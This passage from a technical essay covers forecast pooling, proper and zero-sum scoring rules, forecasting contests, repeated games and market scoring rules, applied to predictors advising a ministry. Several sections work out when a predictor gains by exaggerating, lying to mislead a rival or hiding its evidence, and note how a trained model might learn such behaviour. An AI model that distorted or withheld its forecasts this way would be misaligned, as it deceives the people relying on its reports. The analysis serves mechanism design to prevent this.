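To turn honest reports into a pooled forecast, the ministry can work with odds, meaning the probability of approval divided by the probability of rejection. If the signals are independent given the outcome,

pooled odds = prior odds × (A's odds ÷ prior odds) × (B's odds ÷ prior odds).

With the drug example's prior of 50%, two reports of 80% give odds of 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, or 94.1%, while their average stays at 80%. The ministry does not need to know how reliable each document is, because each report already reflects that. But it does need to know the prior and how far the evidence overlaps. The same two reports of 80% can support very different conclusions:

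| Prior | Evidence behind the two reports | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Independent given the outcome | 94.1% |
| 50% | The same document | 80.0% |
| 50% | Even chance of the same document or independent ones | 85.7% |
| 20% | Independent given the outcome | 98.5% |
| 80% | Independent given the outcome | 80.0% |
| 90% | Independent given the outcome | 64.0% |

In the last row, each predictor has seen a different piece of bad news that lowered its forecast from 90% to 80%. Together, the two pieces lower the pooled forecast below either predictor's own report.

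In the drug example, simple averaging captures about two thirds of the possible improvement over a single predictor. Its expected penalty is about 0.131, compared with 0.160 for one predictor alone and 0.118 for the correct pooled forecast. But averaging falls further behind the pooled forecast as the number of predictors grows. With a very large number of independent signals, the pooled forecast would almost certainly be right. If the regulator is going to approve the drug, though, about 80% of the predictors report 80% and the rest report 20%, so their average is only 68%.

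A principal that does not know the prior or the overlap can use past questions to estimate how to correct the average forecast. Witkowski and colleagues report that pushing the average towards 0 or 1 consistently beats simple averaging in practice. Honest reports help because the correction does not also have to undo strategic distortion.

Wagers solve only part of the problem. Luo and colleagues combine forecasts with weights that add up to one, so two reports of 80% give 80%, whatever the wagers are. This did little harm in their medical test because only one copy had private evidence, and the main task was to find it.

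The informed copy can be hard to find because evidence can make a good forecast less confident. In another of their tests, the questions often suggested a confident answer that the private evidence then weakened. With four copies, giving more weight to confident forecasts produced an error of 44.0 on a 100-point scale, compared with 33.0 for equal weights and 8.7 for learned wagers.

### Contests that pay only the winner

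A contest with one prize is also constant-sum, because one forecaster's win is everyone else's loss, but it does not preserve the incentive to report honestly. Zero-sum scoring subtracts a rival's score from the forecaster's own. To win a contest, a forecaster has to beat the rival's score, and a dishonest forecast can make that more likely even while it lowers the forecaster's own expected score.

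Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, two forecasters put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. She can raise her chance of winning to 80%, by her own estimate, by reporting more than 90%, because she then wins if the event happens.

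This also happens in real competitions. In 2017, the data science platform Kaggle hosted a contest to predict college basketball results. The winner said afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Exaggerated forecasts can still convey what predictors know. Lichtendahl and Winkler found that a decision maker who knows how forecasters exaggerate can correct for it and remain well calibrated. In a later model by Lichtendahl and others, which Witkowski and colleagues cite, the simple average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than the average of honest ones, because averaging pulls forecasts too close to the middle and exaggeration partly offsets this.

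Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a contest with many events can still reward misreporting, though many organisers assume the problem fades with enough events. In their counterexample, one forecaster knows the exact probability of every event, while the others know nothing and stay close to 50%. If the true probabilities are all 90% or 10%, and there are at least 32 events, the informed forecaster does better by reporting 70% or 30% than by staying close to the truth.

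The reason is that the informed forecaster is already far ahead and wants to protect the lead. An event is a miss if the less likely outcome occurs, which should happen 10% of the time. A forecaster who reports 90% loses to a rival who always says 50% if more than 30% of events are misses, while one who reports 70% loses only if more than 40% are.

However, the gain is very small. With 32 events, the honest forecaster would lose less than once in a thousand contests, so a distortion of 20 percentage points increases the chance of winning by less than 0.1 percentage points. A small opposing incentive would outweigh this, but a predictor that maximised only its chance of winning would still distort its report.

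Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants are approximately honest if both are quite uncertain about how their scores will differ and neither expects to be far ahead or behind. This means each has roughly a 20% to 80% chance of winning. Under these conditions, the largest distortion on any event shrinks as the number of events grows. But if one forecaster is consistently better, a long contest makes the result predictable and the conditions fail. With more than two strong contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, which again rewards exaggeration. Monroe and colleagues suggest that organisers limit what the leaderboard reveals, so that contestants do not learn how far ahead or behind they are.

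Witkowski and colleagues proved that a contest that picks its winner without using chance cannot make honesty strictly best, because it has only finitely many possible results while a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities. Their solution is to turn zero-sum scores into chances of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning is 50% plus half of that forecaster's zero-sum score. Maximising the chance of winning is then the same as maximising the expected zero-sum score, so honesty is dominant again.

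The drawback is that the choice of winner is noisy. A, forecasting 80%, would beat an uninformed B only 54.5% of the time, and Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no other strictly honest contest with two forecasters and one event does better. With many independent events, the organiser can hold a lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%.

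## When does a predictor gain by hiding or distorting what it knows?

With sealed forecasts, A does best to be honest because it cannot influence B's forecast. Hudson gives the same reason for the main theorem on zero-sum scoring. If B sees A's forecast before making its own, A may gain by influencing B to make a worse forecast.

### A rival with no evidence of its own

Suppose A has read an encouraging trial report and puts the chance of approval at 80%. B has read nothing, so it waits for A's forecast and copies it. The two forecasts earn the same score, so A's zero-sum score is zero whatever it reports. A therefore loses nothing by lying, and it no longer earns the 0.09 points it would expect against an uninformed rival if forecasts were sealed.

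If A is honest, B does best to copy A, and if B copies, A has no better option than honesty. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, since neither predictor could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

There is also an equilibrium in which A stays silent. Suppose A reports 50% whatever it has read, and B would copy any other forecast that A made. A then scores zero whether it stays at 50% or reports 80%, so it gains nothing by revealing what it has read. The ministry therefore learns nothing, though it would learn the tone of the trial report in the honest equilibrium.

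Very small changes can decide between them. If B answered 50% without looking in one case out of a hundred, A would expect 0.0009 points from reporting 80% and nothing from reporting 50%, so honesty would be strictly best. But if A had to pay even a small fee to read the trial report and B always copied, A could not earn the fee back and would do better not to read it.

A predictable lie is not an equilibrium. If A always reported 20% after an encouraging document and 80% after a discouraging one, B could reverse the forecasts, and A would lose 0.36 points on average.

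### When a later forecast counts for more

Now suppose the ministry asks the same question twice and scores both answers after the regulator rules. It keeps the first-round forecasts sealed until both are in, then publishes them. B, knowing nothing, reports 50% in the first round. In the second round B copies A's first report, while A reports an honest 80% because there is no later round to influence.

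Write r for A's first report. A's expected gains are

round one: 0.09 − (r − 0.8)²

round two: (r − 0.8)².

The second line is B's extra penalty for copying r instead of reporting 80%. A recovers in round two exactly what it lost by lying in round one, so its total is 0.09 whatever it first reports.

If the second round has w times the weight of the first, the total becomes

0.09 + (w − 1)(r − 0.8)².

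Honesty is strictly best for A when the second round counts less than the first (w below 1), but when it counts more (w above 1), A scores strictly higher by misleading B, and gains more from bigger lies. If the second round counts double, A's total is 0.09 for an honest first report, 0.18 for reporting 50%, 0.45 for 20% and 0.73 for 0%. A principal could create such weights by accident. If the ministry asks about one drug this month and three similar drugs next month, and the trial report bears equally on all of them, the second round carries three times the weight of the first.

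A rational B would not keep copying A when A has such a strong reason to lie. When the second round counts double, B's best defence is to move only halfway from 50% towards A's first report. If that report lies a distance d from 50%, A's total is 0.18 − d²/2, so A does best to report exactly 50%. B cannot push A below 0.18, because A can secure that much by reporting 50% first and 80% second. If B is rational, the extra weight leads A to hide its evidence in the first round, and the ministry gets A's honest forecast only in the second.

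### A rival with evidence of its own

Suppose next that there is one round, B has read the inspection record, and B sees A's report r before answering. B assumes r is honest and combines it with its own evidence into a pooled forecast, q. If A is honest, B's forecast draws on two documents and A's on only one, so A loses about 0.042 points on average in the drug example.

To see whether a small lie would help, let A's true belief be a, and suppose it reports r = a + e.

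1. A's own expected penalty rises by e², the usual cost of misreporting.
2. B's forecast moves by about e × dq/dr, where dq/dr is the rate at which the pooled forecast changes with A's report.
3. With an honest report, B's forecast would have been the correct one given both documents. Moving it away from there raises B's expected penalty by the square of the movement, e² × (dq/dr)².
4. A does not know what B has read, so it averages over the possibilities. Its net gain from the lie is about e² × (E[(dq/dr)²] − 1).

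A therefore gains from a small lie in either direction if the expected square of dq/dr exceeds 1. A rival that has no information of its own and copies A has dq/dr equal to 1, which is why A was indifferent in that case.

Suppose B's signal points the right way with probability b, and let g be the probability A assigns to the signal B received. Bayes' rule gives dq/dr = b(1 − b)/g². If a and b are both 90%, A assigns a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% to B's signal agreeing with its own, and 18% to it disagreeing. The expected square of dq/dr is about 0.82 × 0.134² + 0.18 × 2.78² = 1.40, so A gains by lying. If both are 60%, it is about 0.93, and A does not gain from a small lie.

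| A's belief and accuracy of B's signal | dq/dr if B's signal agrees | dq/dr if it disagrees | Expected square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.89 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.35 | 1.56 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 2.78 | 1.40 |

Almost all of the gain from misreporting comes from cases where the predictors' signals disagree. When two strong signals conflict, B's forecast is near 50%, and each percentage point that A adds to its report moves B's forecast by almost three points. If A's belief and B's accuracy are equal, small lies start to benefit A when both are at about 85%.

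This test covers only small lies. In the drug example, at 80%, a large lie can gain points even though a small one loses them. If A reports 100% and B believes it, no inspection record can change B's mind, so B reports 100% as well. The two scores are then equal, so A gets zero instead of losing 0.042. Reporting 0% has the same effect.

B can protect itself if it knows what kinds of evidence A might have. No trial report in the example justifies a forecast above 80% or below 20%. If B treats any more extreme report as 80% or 20%, A does best by reporting honestly. When both figures are 90%, a similar cap stops exaggeration, but A can still gain up to 0.0001 points by lowering its report to about 88%. The danger is greater when A's evidence could be of any strength, because B then cannot recognise an exaggerated number.

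A scored forecast is still more credible than an unscored remark, because the e² term penalizes lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies senders whose penalty is smallest when they tell the truth and grows with each further step away from it. With such a penalty, communication becomes costly signalling, and a receiver can learn something from how far the sender was willing to depart from the truth.

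Whether a trained predictor would discover these lies depends on its training. Hudson's toy experiments gave a model no reward for misleading its rival, because they held the rival's forecast fixed. But Hudson lists other ways a model could come to exploit the effects of its forecasts on the world. It might search for the report with the highest expected score, or developers might keep whichever models score best. A model trained only on past data might also behave differently once it could influence events. A predictor could come to exploit its effect on a rival that reads its forecasts in the same ways.

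### Using a secret without giving it away

In a game with many rounds, an informed player must weigh what it gains in the current round against what its opponent learns and can use in later ones. Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* collects research he did on this problem with Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns between 1965 and 1968, as part of a study of arms control negotiations.

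In the basic model, two players repeatedly play one zero-sum game, drawn at random from several at the start. Only one player knows which game it is. Each sees the other's moves, but neither sees the payoffs during play, and both care about their long-run average payoff.

Let p be the probability that the uninformed player gives to one of two possible games, and let u(p) be the average payoff that the informed player can guarantee without ever using the information. Aumann and Maschler proved that the value of the long game is the concave envelope of u at p. The envelope is the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below the graph of u, like a string stretched over the graph.

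Renault's encyclopedia article *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (2018), which shares its title with the book, explains why the informed player can reach the envelope. The player makes one random choice at the start, with odds that depend on the secret. The opponent sees the result and updates from p to one of several new beliefs. By setting the odds, the informed player can produce any set of new beliefs that averages to p. The player then ignores the secret for the rest of the game and earns the average of u over the new beliefs. The best such average is the height of the envelope at p.

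The informed player cannot do better because the opponent's belief changes only when the informed player's moves depend on the secret, and the squared changes add up to at most p(1 − p) on average, however long the game lasts. Aaronson's bound on conversations uses the same kind of argument. After enough rounds the belief barely changes, so the informed player must be playing almost as if they didn't know the secret, and gets little more than u at whatever belief the opponent has reached.

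Renault gives three small games. The best strategy is to hide everything in the first, reveal everything in the second and reveal only part in the third. The first two can be told as a story about a smuggler who takes one of two roads each night and a guard who watches one of them.

**Hiding.** Suppose a smuggler and a guard each choose one of two roads every night, and only one road leads to a buyer. The smuggler knows which, while the guard initially thinks both are equally likely. The smuggler earns 1 by taking the buyer's road while the guard is on the other. The guard later learns which road the smuggler took, but not whether there was a sale. If the smuggler always takes the buyer's road, the guard will watch that road from the second night on, and the smuggler will earn nothing more. If the smuggler chooses a road by coin toss every night, the average stays at 1/4 per night. Here u(p)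 = p(1 − p) is already concave, so revealing anything lowers the long-run average.

**Revealing.** Now the only stake is a fine of 1, which the guard can impose on one of the roads but not on the other. The smuggler knows which road is safe and takes it every night. The guard soon works out which road that is but can't impose the fine there, so the smuggler never pays. Choosing a road by coin toss would cost the smuggler 1/4 a night on average. Here u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative in between, so the envelope is zero everywhere.

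**Revealing in part.** The third game has two equally likely states, a and b. The informed player chooses Top or Bottom, the opponent chooses a column, and the payoffs to the informed player are these:

| State and informed player's move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| a, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| b, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| b, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The informed player averages 0 by revealing nothing, because the opponent then plays Right, and also by revealing everything, because the opponent then plays Middle in state a and Left in state b. The best plan is to pick one row at the start and play it throughout, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b. An opponent who sees Top then assigns 75% probability to state a, and the three columns give the informed player averages of 3, 1 and 1. By symmetry, the same holds for Bottom. The plan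 therefore guarantees an average of 1, the value of the game, and the opponent never becomes more than 75% sure of the state.

These results concern the average payoff over a very long run. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) studies the same kind of game under other ways of valuing an endless series of payoffs.

### Repeated scoring leaves little to protect

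Zero-sum scoring of the same question over many rounds is a game of this type. If A never used its evidence, both predictors would report the prior and A would score zero, whatever the prior is, so u and its envelope are zero everywhere. A's average gain per round must therefore shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows.

A's total could still grow. Sandomirskiy (2015), in *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values*, calls such games "almost-fair" because they become fair if the informed player forgets their private information. If the number of possible moves is finite, the informed player's total gain grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

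With the Brier score and equal weights, more rounds do not raise the total A can expect to gain. The public forecast is the probability that a rational onlooker would hold after seeing A's reports so far. If B reports this forecast, A's expected gain in a round is at most the forecast's average squared change. A's evidence can move the forecast no further than from 50% to 80% or 20%, so these squared changes add up to at most 0.09 on average. So A can expect at most 0.09 points in total, and an honest first report earns all of it at once. If the rounds have different weights, A does best to reveal its evidence in the round with the most weight. A ministry that wants early disclosure from a predictor facing an uninformed rival should therefore give the first round at least as much weight as any later one.

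### An insider with a captive counterparty

Trading gives an insider a stronger reason to reveal information slowly. *On the strategic origin of Brownian motion in finance* (Moussa Saley and De Meyer, 2003) studies an insider who repeatedly trades a risky asset with an uninformed opponent. In the simplest version, the asset is worth either 0 or 1, and the insider knows which. In each round, both players name a price at the same time, and whoever names the higher price buys one unit from the other at that price.

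An insider who always bid high for a valuable asset and low for a worthless one would reveal the secret in the first round. De Meyer (2010), in *Price dynamics on a stock market with asymmetric information*, explains that the insider does better to choose each price at random, with odds that depend on the secret. The opponent then learns a little from each price, and some of the randomness of prices in the model comes from the insider protecting the secret. As the number of rounds grows, the path of the public price approaches a process driven by Brownian motion, the continuous random movement that financial modelers usually assume without explaining.

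De Meyer also gives an exact formula for the insider's total gain. It is the average value of L × S when L, the asset's worth, and S, a sum of independent random numbers between −1 and 1 with one for each round, are matched as favourably as possible. If the asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, the formula gives the following results:

| Rounds | Insider's total gain | Gain per round |
|---|---|---|
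| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 23 | 0.0023 |

The insider's total profit in the trading game grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the Brier total stays at 0.09, because the two schemes reward small disclosures differently. In the trading game, a disclosure that moves the public price half as far earns about half as much. The squared price movements have a fixed total, so the insider can make four times as many disclosures of half the size and earn about twice as much overall. Under the Brier score, a disclosure of half the size earns only a quarter as much, so splitting the information across more rounds gains nothing.

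By the last round the public price equals the asset's true value, so the insider's strategy only delays disclosure. *Bid-Ask Price Competition with Asymmetric Information between Market Makers* (Calcagno and Lovo, 2005) studies one informed dealer who competes repeatedly with uninformed ones. Every dealer can see the informed dealer's quotes, but prices are certain to reflect all the private information only at the last stage. In the paper's equilibrium, the informed dealer influences the others' beliefs and may mislead them.

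If prices can move only in fixed steps, such as whole cents, the insider cannot profit from revealing a tiny amount of information, because even the smallest useful price change reveals a lot. Sandomirskiy reports that the insider's total gain then stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts, and that the insider reveals the secret within a finite number of rounds. Coarse price steps can therefore make a strategic insider disclose sooner, although rounding destroys information when predictors exchange forecasts honestly.

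All of this depends on the opponent having to play, since the no-trade theorem implies that an uninformed player would rather not. De Meyer answers that some people have to trade, much like predictors that must answer. For example, a market maker commits to buying and selling at its posted prices, and most exchanges limit how far apart those prices may be.

### Why opponents learn nothing from talk

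Suppose forecasts are sealed again, but A can first send B an unscored message. B has no evidence of its own. A can guarantee itself an expected gain of at least its usual 0.09 points by sending a meaningless message and forecasting honestly. B can prevent A from expecting more than 0.09 by ignoring all messages and reporting 50%. A's expected gain is therefore 0.09 in every equilibrium. If a message improved B's forecast, A would expect less than 0.09, so it would send a meaningless message instead.

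A would gain much more, 0.36 points, if it lied that the trial report was discouraging and B believed it, because B would then report 20%. B knows this, so it has no reason to believe anything A tells it. The same argument applies to any two-player zero-sum game, because each player can secure the value of the game without listening to the other or telling it anything.

Talk can be useful when interests conflict only in part. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) analyse an informed adviser who repeatedly counsels a decision-maker with different goals. They find that efficient agreements that the two would not want to renegotiate involve a compromise, in which, for example, the adviser might tell the truth and the decision-maker might not take full advantage of it. Two predictors under zero-sum scoring cannot both gain from such a deal, because their combined score is always zero.

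### Evidence that a rival can check

A document differs from a claim because A can withhold the trial report but may be unable to fake it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows how much this can matter. In its example, a salesman has data about a product's quality and earns a commission that rises with the quantity sold. The salesman can conceal data but cannot falsify them, and the buyer can tell when something is missing.

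In this setting the salesman always discloses everything that matters to the buyer. He could reveal all the data, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer with at least as high an estimate of quality as the full data would. But a rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, so if they were higher than the full data justify in some cases, they would have to be lower in others. They must therefore match what the full data justify in every case. The buyer enforces this by assuming that anything withheld is as bad as possible. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) makes essentially the same argument.

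Milgrom finds that if the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman presents the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one presented. The result also weakens if the buyer cannot tell whether data are missing. A ministry that does not know which documents a predictor has received would face this problem.

Suspicion does not force disclosure between rival predictors. Milgrom's salesman always wants the buyer to think better of the product, so the buyer can assume that missing data are unfavorable. By contrast, A gains when B is wrong, and the direction of B's most damaging error depends on what the document contains. If B treats silence as bad news and forecasts 20%, A gains by staying silent when the report is encouraging. If B treats silence as good news, A gains by staying silent when the report is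 discouraging. No interpretation of silence makes A disclose both kinds of report, so A withholds the document, B reports 50%, and A earns its 0.09 points. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (2014) gives general conditions for full disclosure in terms of what players would gain by passing for someone with different information. In the drug example, A always gains by passing for a predictor with the opposite report.

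With more than two predictors, two of them can both gain by exchanging checkable evidence, because they have a common opponent. Suppose A and B exchange their documents while a third predictor, C, learns nothing. A and B each improve their own expected score by 0.042 and lose half of the other's improvement, for a net gain of 0.021, while C loses 0.042. But a predictor that gives up its document and gets nothing back loses 0.021, so the exchange has to be simultaneous or enforceable. With only two predictors, the improvements cancel and neither gains from an exchange.

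The prospects for learning the truth are much better when opponents address a third party instead of each other. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) consider lobbyists on opposite sides of a bill who commission studies to sway a politician. The lobbyists choose their studies at the same time, before seeing any results, and the politician sees both the designs and the findings. Each lobbyist could commission a study that settles the question, so in equilibrium neither does worse than if the truth came out. If the politician were left uncertain, one side could gain by commissioning a more revealing study. When the question has only two possible answers, the politician learns the truth in every equilibrium unless the lobbyists do not care what the politician believes.

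Zero-sum scoring rewards predictors for accuracy, not for changing the ministry's mind, so it does not by itself create this kind of contest. The ministry would have to set one up, for instance by rewarding A for arguing that the regulator will approve the drug and B for arguing the opposite. It would also need predictors that can gather more evidence. Ravindran and Cui find that their result can fail if the lobbyists can choose from only a few kinds of study, and that competition can then even reduce what the politician learns. A predictor with one noisy document and no way to investigate further is similarly limited.

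## Does a subsidy from outside restore disclosure?

Under zero-sum scoring, a predictor can gain from its evidence only what its rivals lose. A subsidy removes that limit, so all predictors can gain together. The standard way to provide a subsidy is the market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007) designed to work with one forecaster or many in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. The subsidy removes the predictors' reason to refuse a bet. Whether they then reveal their evidence promptly, late or never depends on the question and on how their pieces of evidence relate to each other.

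### How a market scoring rule pays

The ministry publishes an opening forecast, and the predictors take turns revising it. Once the outcome is known, each predictor receives the score of its new forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced. A predictor that leaves the forecast unchanged receives zero.

With the logarithmic score, a predictor who moves the forecast from p to p′ receives ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not. Suppose the ministry opens the forecast at 50% and both documents are encouraging. A moves the forecast to 80%, then B combines A's forecast with the inspection record and moves it to 94.1%.

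| | Drug approved | Drug not approved |
|---|---|---|
| A moves the forecast from 50% to 80% | +0.470 | −0.916 |
| B moves the forecast from 80% to 94.1% | +0.163 | −1.224 |
| Ministry's total payment | 0.633 | −2.140 |

If the regulator rejects the drug after two encouraging documents, the predictors pay the ministry.

Write s₀ for the score of the opening forecast and s₁ to s_T for the scores of the revisions. The payments add up to

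(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (s_T − s_{T−1}) = s_T − s₀.

Every score in between cancels, because the ministry pays it to one predictor and collects it from the next. The ministry therefore pays only for the total improvement, however many predictors take part and however often they revise. If the opening forecast is 50%, it pays at most ln 2, about 0.693, because no forecast can do better than 100% on an event that happens. The ministry can strengthen the incentives by multiplying all payments by a constant b, which raises this limit in proportion.

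Hanson shows that a sponsor minimises its expected cost by using its own belief as the opening forecast. If that belief is a probability p, the expected cost is at most its entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.693 at 50% and 0.325 at 10%. If the ministry carelessly opened at 30% when everybody's prior was 50%, it would waste money, because the first predictor could expect to earn 0.087 for moving the forecast to 50% without disclosing any evidence.

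The same rule can run as a market in shares that pay 1 if the regulator approves the drug. The ministry's software always offers to buy or sell, and its price rises as traders buy. To move the price from 0.50 to 0.80, A buys 1.386 shares for a total of 0.916. A therefore gains 0.470 on approval and loses 0.916 on rejection, as in the table. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) reports that software companies ran markets of this type for Ford, Chevron and General Electric.

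### Why the no-trade theorem no longer applies

The proof that a pure bet cannot attract both sides requires their expected gains to sum to zero. Under a market scoring rule, those gains sum to the expected improvement in the forecast, which is positive if anyone has useful evidence. Averaged over everything the two documents might show, A expects to earn 0.193 and B 0.127, and the ministry expects to pay 0.319. Even a poorly informed predictor cannot expect to lose, because it can leave the forecast unchanged.

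Traders also don't need to find someone to bet against. Hanson points out in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that with few traders the mechanism works like an ordinary scoring rule. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) add in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that it can induce even a single trader to reveal information, which is impossible in a standard auction market without a market maker.

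The subsidy also changes how A is affected when B reads A's forecast. Under zero-sum scoring, A's score falls when B uses that forecast to improve its own. If each predictor has only one turn in the subsidised market, A's payment depends only on the opening forecast, A's own forecast and the outcome. B's later improvement doesn't reduce that payment, so A does best to report honestly even though B will read the report.

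A subsidy can also pay for research. Under zero-sum scoring, A can't earn back even a small fee for reading the trial report if its rival always copies. In a subsidised market, A expects to earn 0.193b if it moves first, so the ministry can cover the fee by raising b.

If the ministry charged an entry fee to recover its money, refusal would return. If it charged each predictor half the expected cost, about 0.160, B would expect to lose 0.033 and would stay out. The subsidy also restores the incentive that zero-sum scoring was meant to remove, because predictors that share it gain when outcomes become easier to predict.

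### Which questions the traders will eventually answer

A predictor with many turns may hold evidence back and use it later. Ostrovsky studied whether the evidence comes out in the end.

In his model, a finite number of traders share a prior over a finite set of states. Each learns which cell of their own partition contains the true state, and their combined information identifies it. They take turns revising a public forecast of a security's value, infinitely many times before a deadline. They are then paid under a strictly proper market scoring rule, possibly with a discount on later payments. The traders are risk-neutral and strategic, so they may bluff, wait or choose at random.

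The answer depends on whether the security is separable. A security is non-separable if, under some prior, every trader would value it at the same number v whatever they had observed, even though it is worth something else in at least one possible state. Otherwise, it is separable.

Ostrovsky proved that if a security is separable, the forecast converges to the security's true value under every prior and in every equilibrium. If it is non-separable, the forecast does not converge to that value for some prior and some equilibrium.

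The proof for separable securities works by contradiction.

1. Imagine an onlooker who knows the prior and the traders' strategies but sees only the forecasts. The onlooker's probabilities cannot move in a direction that the onlooker could have predicted, and they stay between 0 and 1, so they must eventually settle down.
2. Suppose they settle while two different values of the security still look possible. Separability means that at least one trader then has a chance of seeing something that changes their valuation. Before looking at their own signal, this trader can expect to earn at least some fixed amount from a single correction, whatever the current forecast is.
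3. Because the onlooker's beliefs have settled, that opportunity keeps coming back, however late it gets.
4. Without discounting, the trader's expected profits add up to a finite total, so the amount still to come must shrink towards zero. At some point, one correction would be worth more than everything the trader's strategy was still going to earn. The trader is therefore not maximising profit, which contradicts equilibrium. A similar argument covers discounted payments.
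5. If the onlooker's beliefs settle on the true value but the forecast does not, even somebody without private information could profit by correcting it.

The matching-coins security fails the test because each trader values it at 1/2 whichever side their own coin shows. Neither can expect to profit from moving the forecast, so step 2 does not apply. A subsidy does not help because it pays for improvements to the forecast, and neither trader can make one alone.

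Ostrovsky also gives an algebraic test for separability, based on work by DeMarzo and Skiadas. A security passes if, for every number v, each trader's possible signals can be given numerical weights so that the sum of the traders' weights is positive wherever the security is worth more than v and negative wherever it is worth less. For a security that pays 1 if both coins show heads, a weight of +1 for heads and −3 for tails works for any v between 0 and 1, since the sum is +2 for two heads and negative otherwise. For the matching security and v = 1/2, the sums would have to be positive for two heads and for two tails, and negative for the two mixed results. No weights can do this, because the two positive sums and the two negative sums use the same four weights and so must have the same total.

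Two broad classes of securities pass the test. In the first, the security's value is the lowest, highest or middle of the traders' signals, or the signal at any other fixed rank. In the second, the value always rises, or always falls, with a sum of the signals. The drug question belongs to the second class if we treat the pooled forecast as the security's value, because that forecast rises with the number of encouraging documents.

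The theorem applies to every equilibrium but does not guarantee that one exists, and Ostrovsky left the question of existence open for the undiscounted game. He also asked what happens to a non-separable security if the prior differs slightly from the one that causes the failure. For almost every prior, any equilibrium in which traders do not randomise still reveals the security's value, but he could not say whether equilibria in which they randomise also reveal it.

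Later work shows that separability is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for a security's price to reach its true value. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* proves that the price of a non-separable security also gets there if the security meets a condition on what traders can verify about whether its value is above or below a threshold. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found that separable securities can fail if some traders have imprecise probabilities and dislike that ambiguity. The uninformed market maker's opening price can then affect how much information traders reveal, and their experiment confirmed this. They define a narrower class of "strongly separable" securities that avoids both problems.

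### Choosing what the market trades

A sponsor can sometimes make up for a bad question by adding another. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) describes an election market with two traders. One knows whether a candidate will win the Iowa caucus. The other, a political analyst, knows whether the Iowa and national results will match, but not what either will be. As with the matching coins, the price of a security on the national election stays at 50 cents.

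If the market also offers a security on Iowa, the first trader moves that security's price to zero or one dollar. The analyst sees this, works out who will win nationally and moves the price of the national security. The Iowa security draws out the missing evidence even if the sponsor has no interest in Iowa.

Chen and colleagues call a set of securities informative if it is separable and the sponsor can use its prices to work out the probability of the event it cares about. In a separable set, prices come to reflect everything the traders know. A security that always pays one dollar is separable, but the sponsor learns nothing about the event from its price.

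If the sponsor does not know what kinds of evidence the traders hold, only a complete market, such as one with a separate security for each state, is certain to reveal the probability of every event. A presidential election would need more than 2⁵⁰ securities. Asking about only one event may not help much. If the event happens in m states and fails to happen in k, the number of securities needed to cover all possible kinds of evidence is at least one less than the smaller of m and k. The sponsor would need at least 511 securities to find out whether ten coins show an even number of heads.

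A sponsor that does know what kinds of evidence are possible needs only one security. The sponsor assigns each possible signal its own power of ten, and the security pays the sum for the signals the traders received. With two coins, heads and tails could count as 1 and 10 for the first trader, and as 100 and 1,000 for the second. A value of 1,001 then means that the first coin shows heads and the second shows tails. The security is separable because its value is a sum of signals, but traders may find it strange. Choosing the smallest informative set from a menu of more natural securities is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

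The simpler lesson can apply to AI evaluation. The ministry can ask the predictors about the tone of the trial report as well as about approval if it can check the answer afterwards.

### When traders hurry and when they wait

Separability ensures that the forecast gets there eventually, but a ministry may have to act before then. Suppose A has the first and last turns and B has the turn in between. A's two payments are

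(s_first − s_opening) + (s_last − s_B) = (s_first − s_B) + (s_last − s_opening).

The first bracket on the right is A's zero-sum score against B. The second is the total improvement, which A's first forecast cannot change as long as A can work out B's evidence by the last turn. So A has the same incentives when choosing its first forecast as it would under zero-sum scoring with a rival that reads its forecasts. The subsidy makes it profitable to take part, but the predictors still compete over who earns it.

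Whether A should speak at once depends on whether its evidence earns more when added to the forecast before B's or after. In the drug example, the first document to enter the forecast earns 0.193 on average and the second earns 0.127, so A does better by speaking at once than by letting B go first.

Suppose predictors A and B each see one fair coin and must forecast whether both show heads. The opening forecast is 25%. Disclosing the first coin earns 0.216 on average and disclosing the second earns 0.347, because the second removes all remaining uncertainty. A does best to say nothing in its first turn, let B disclose, and collect 0.347 at the end.

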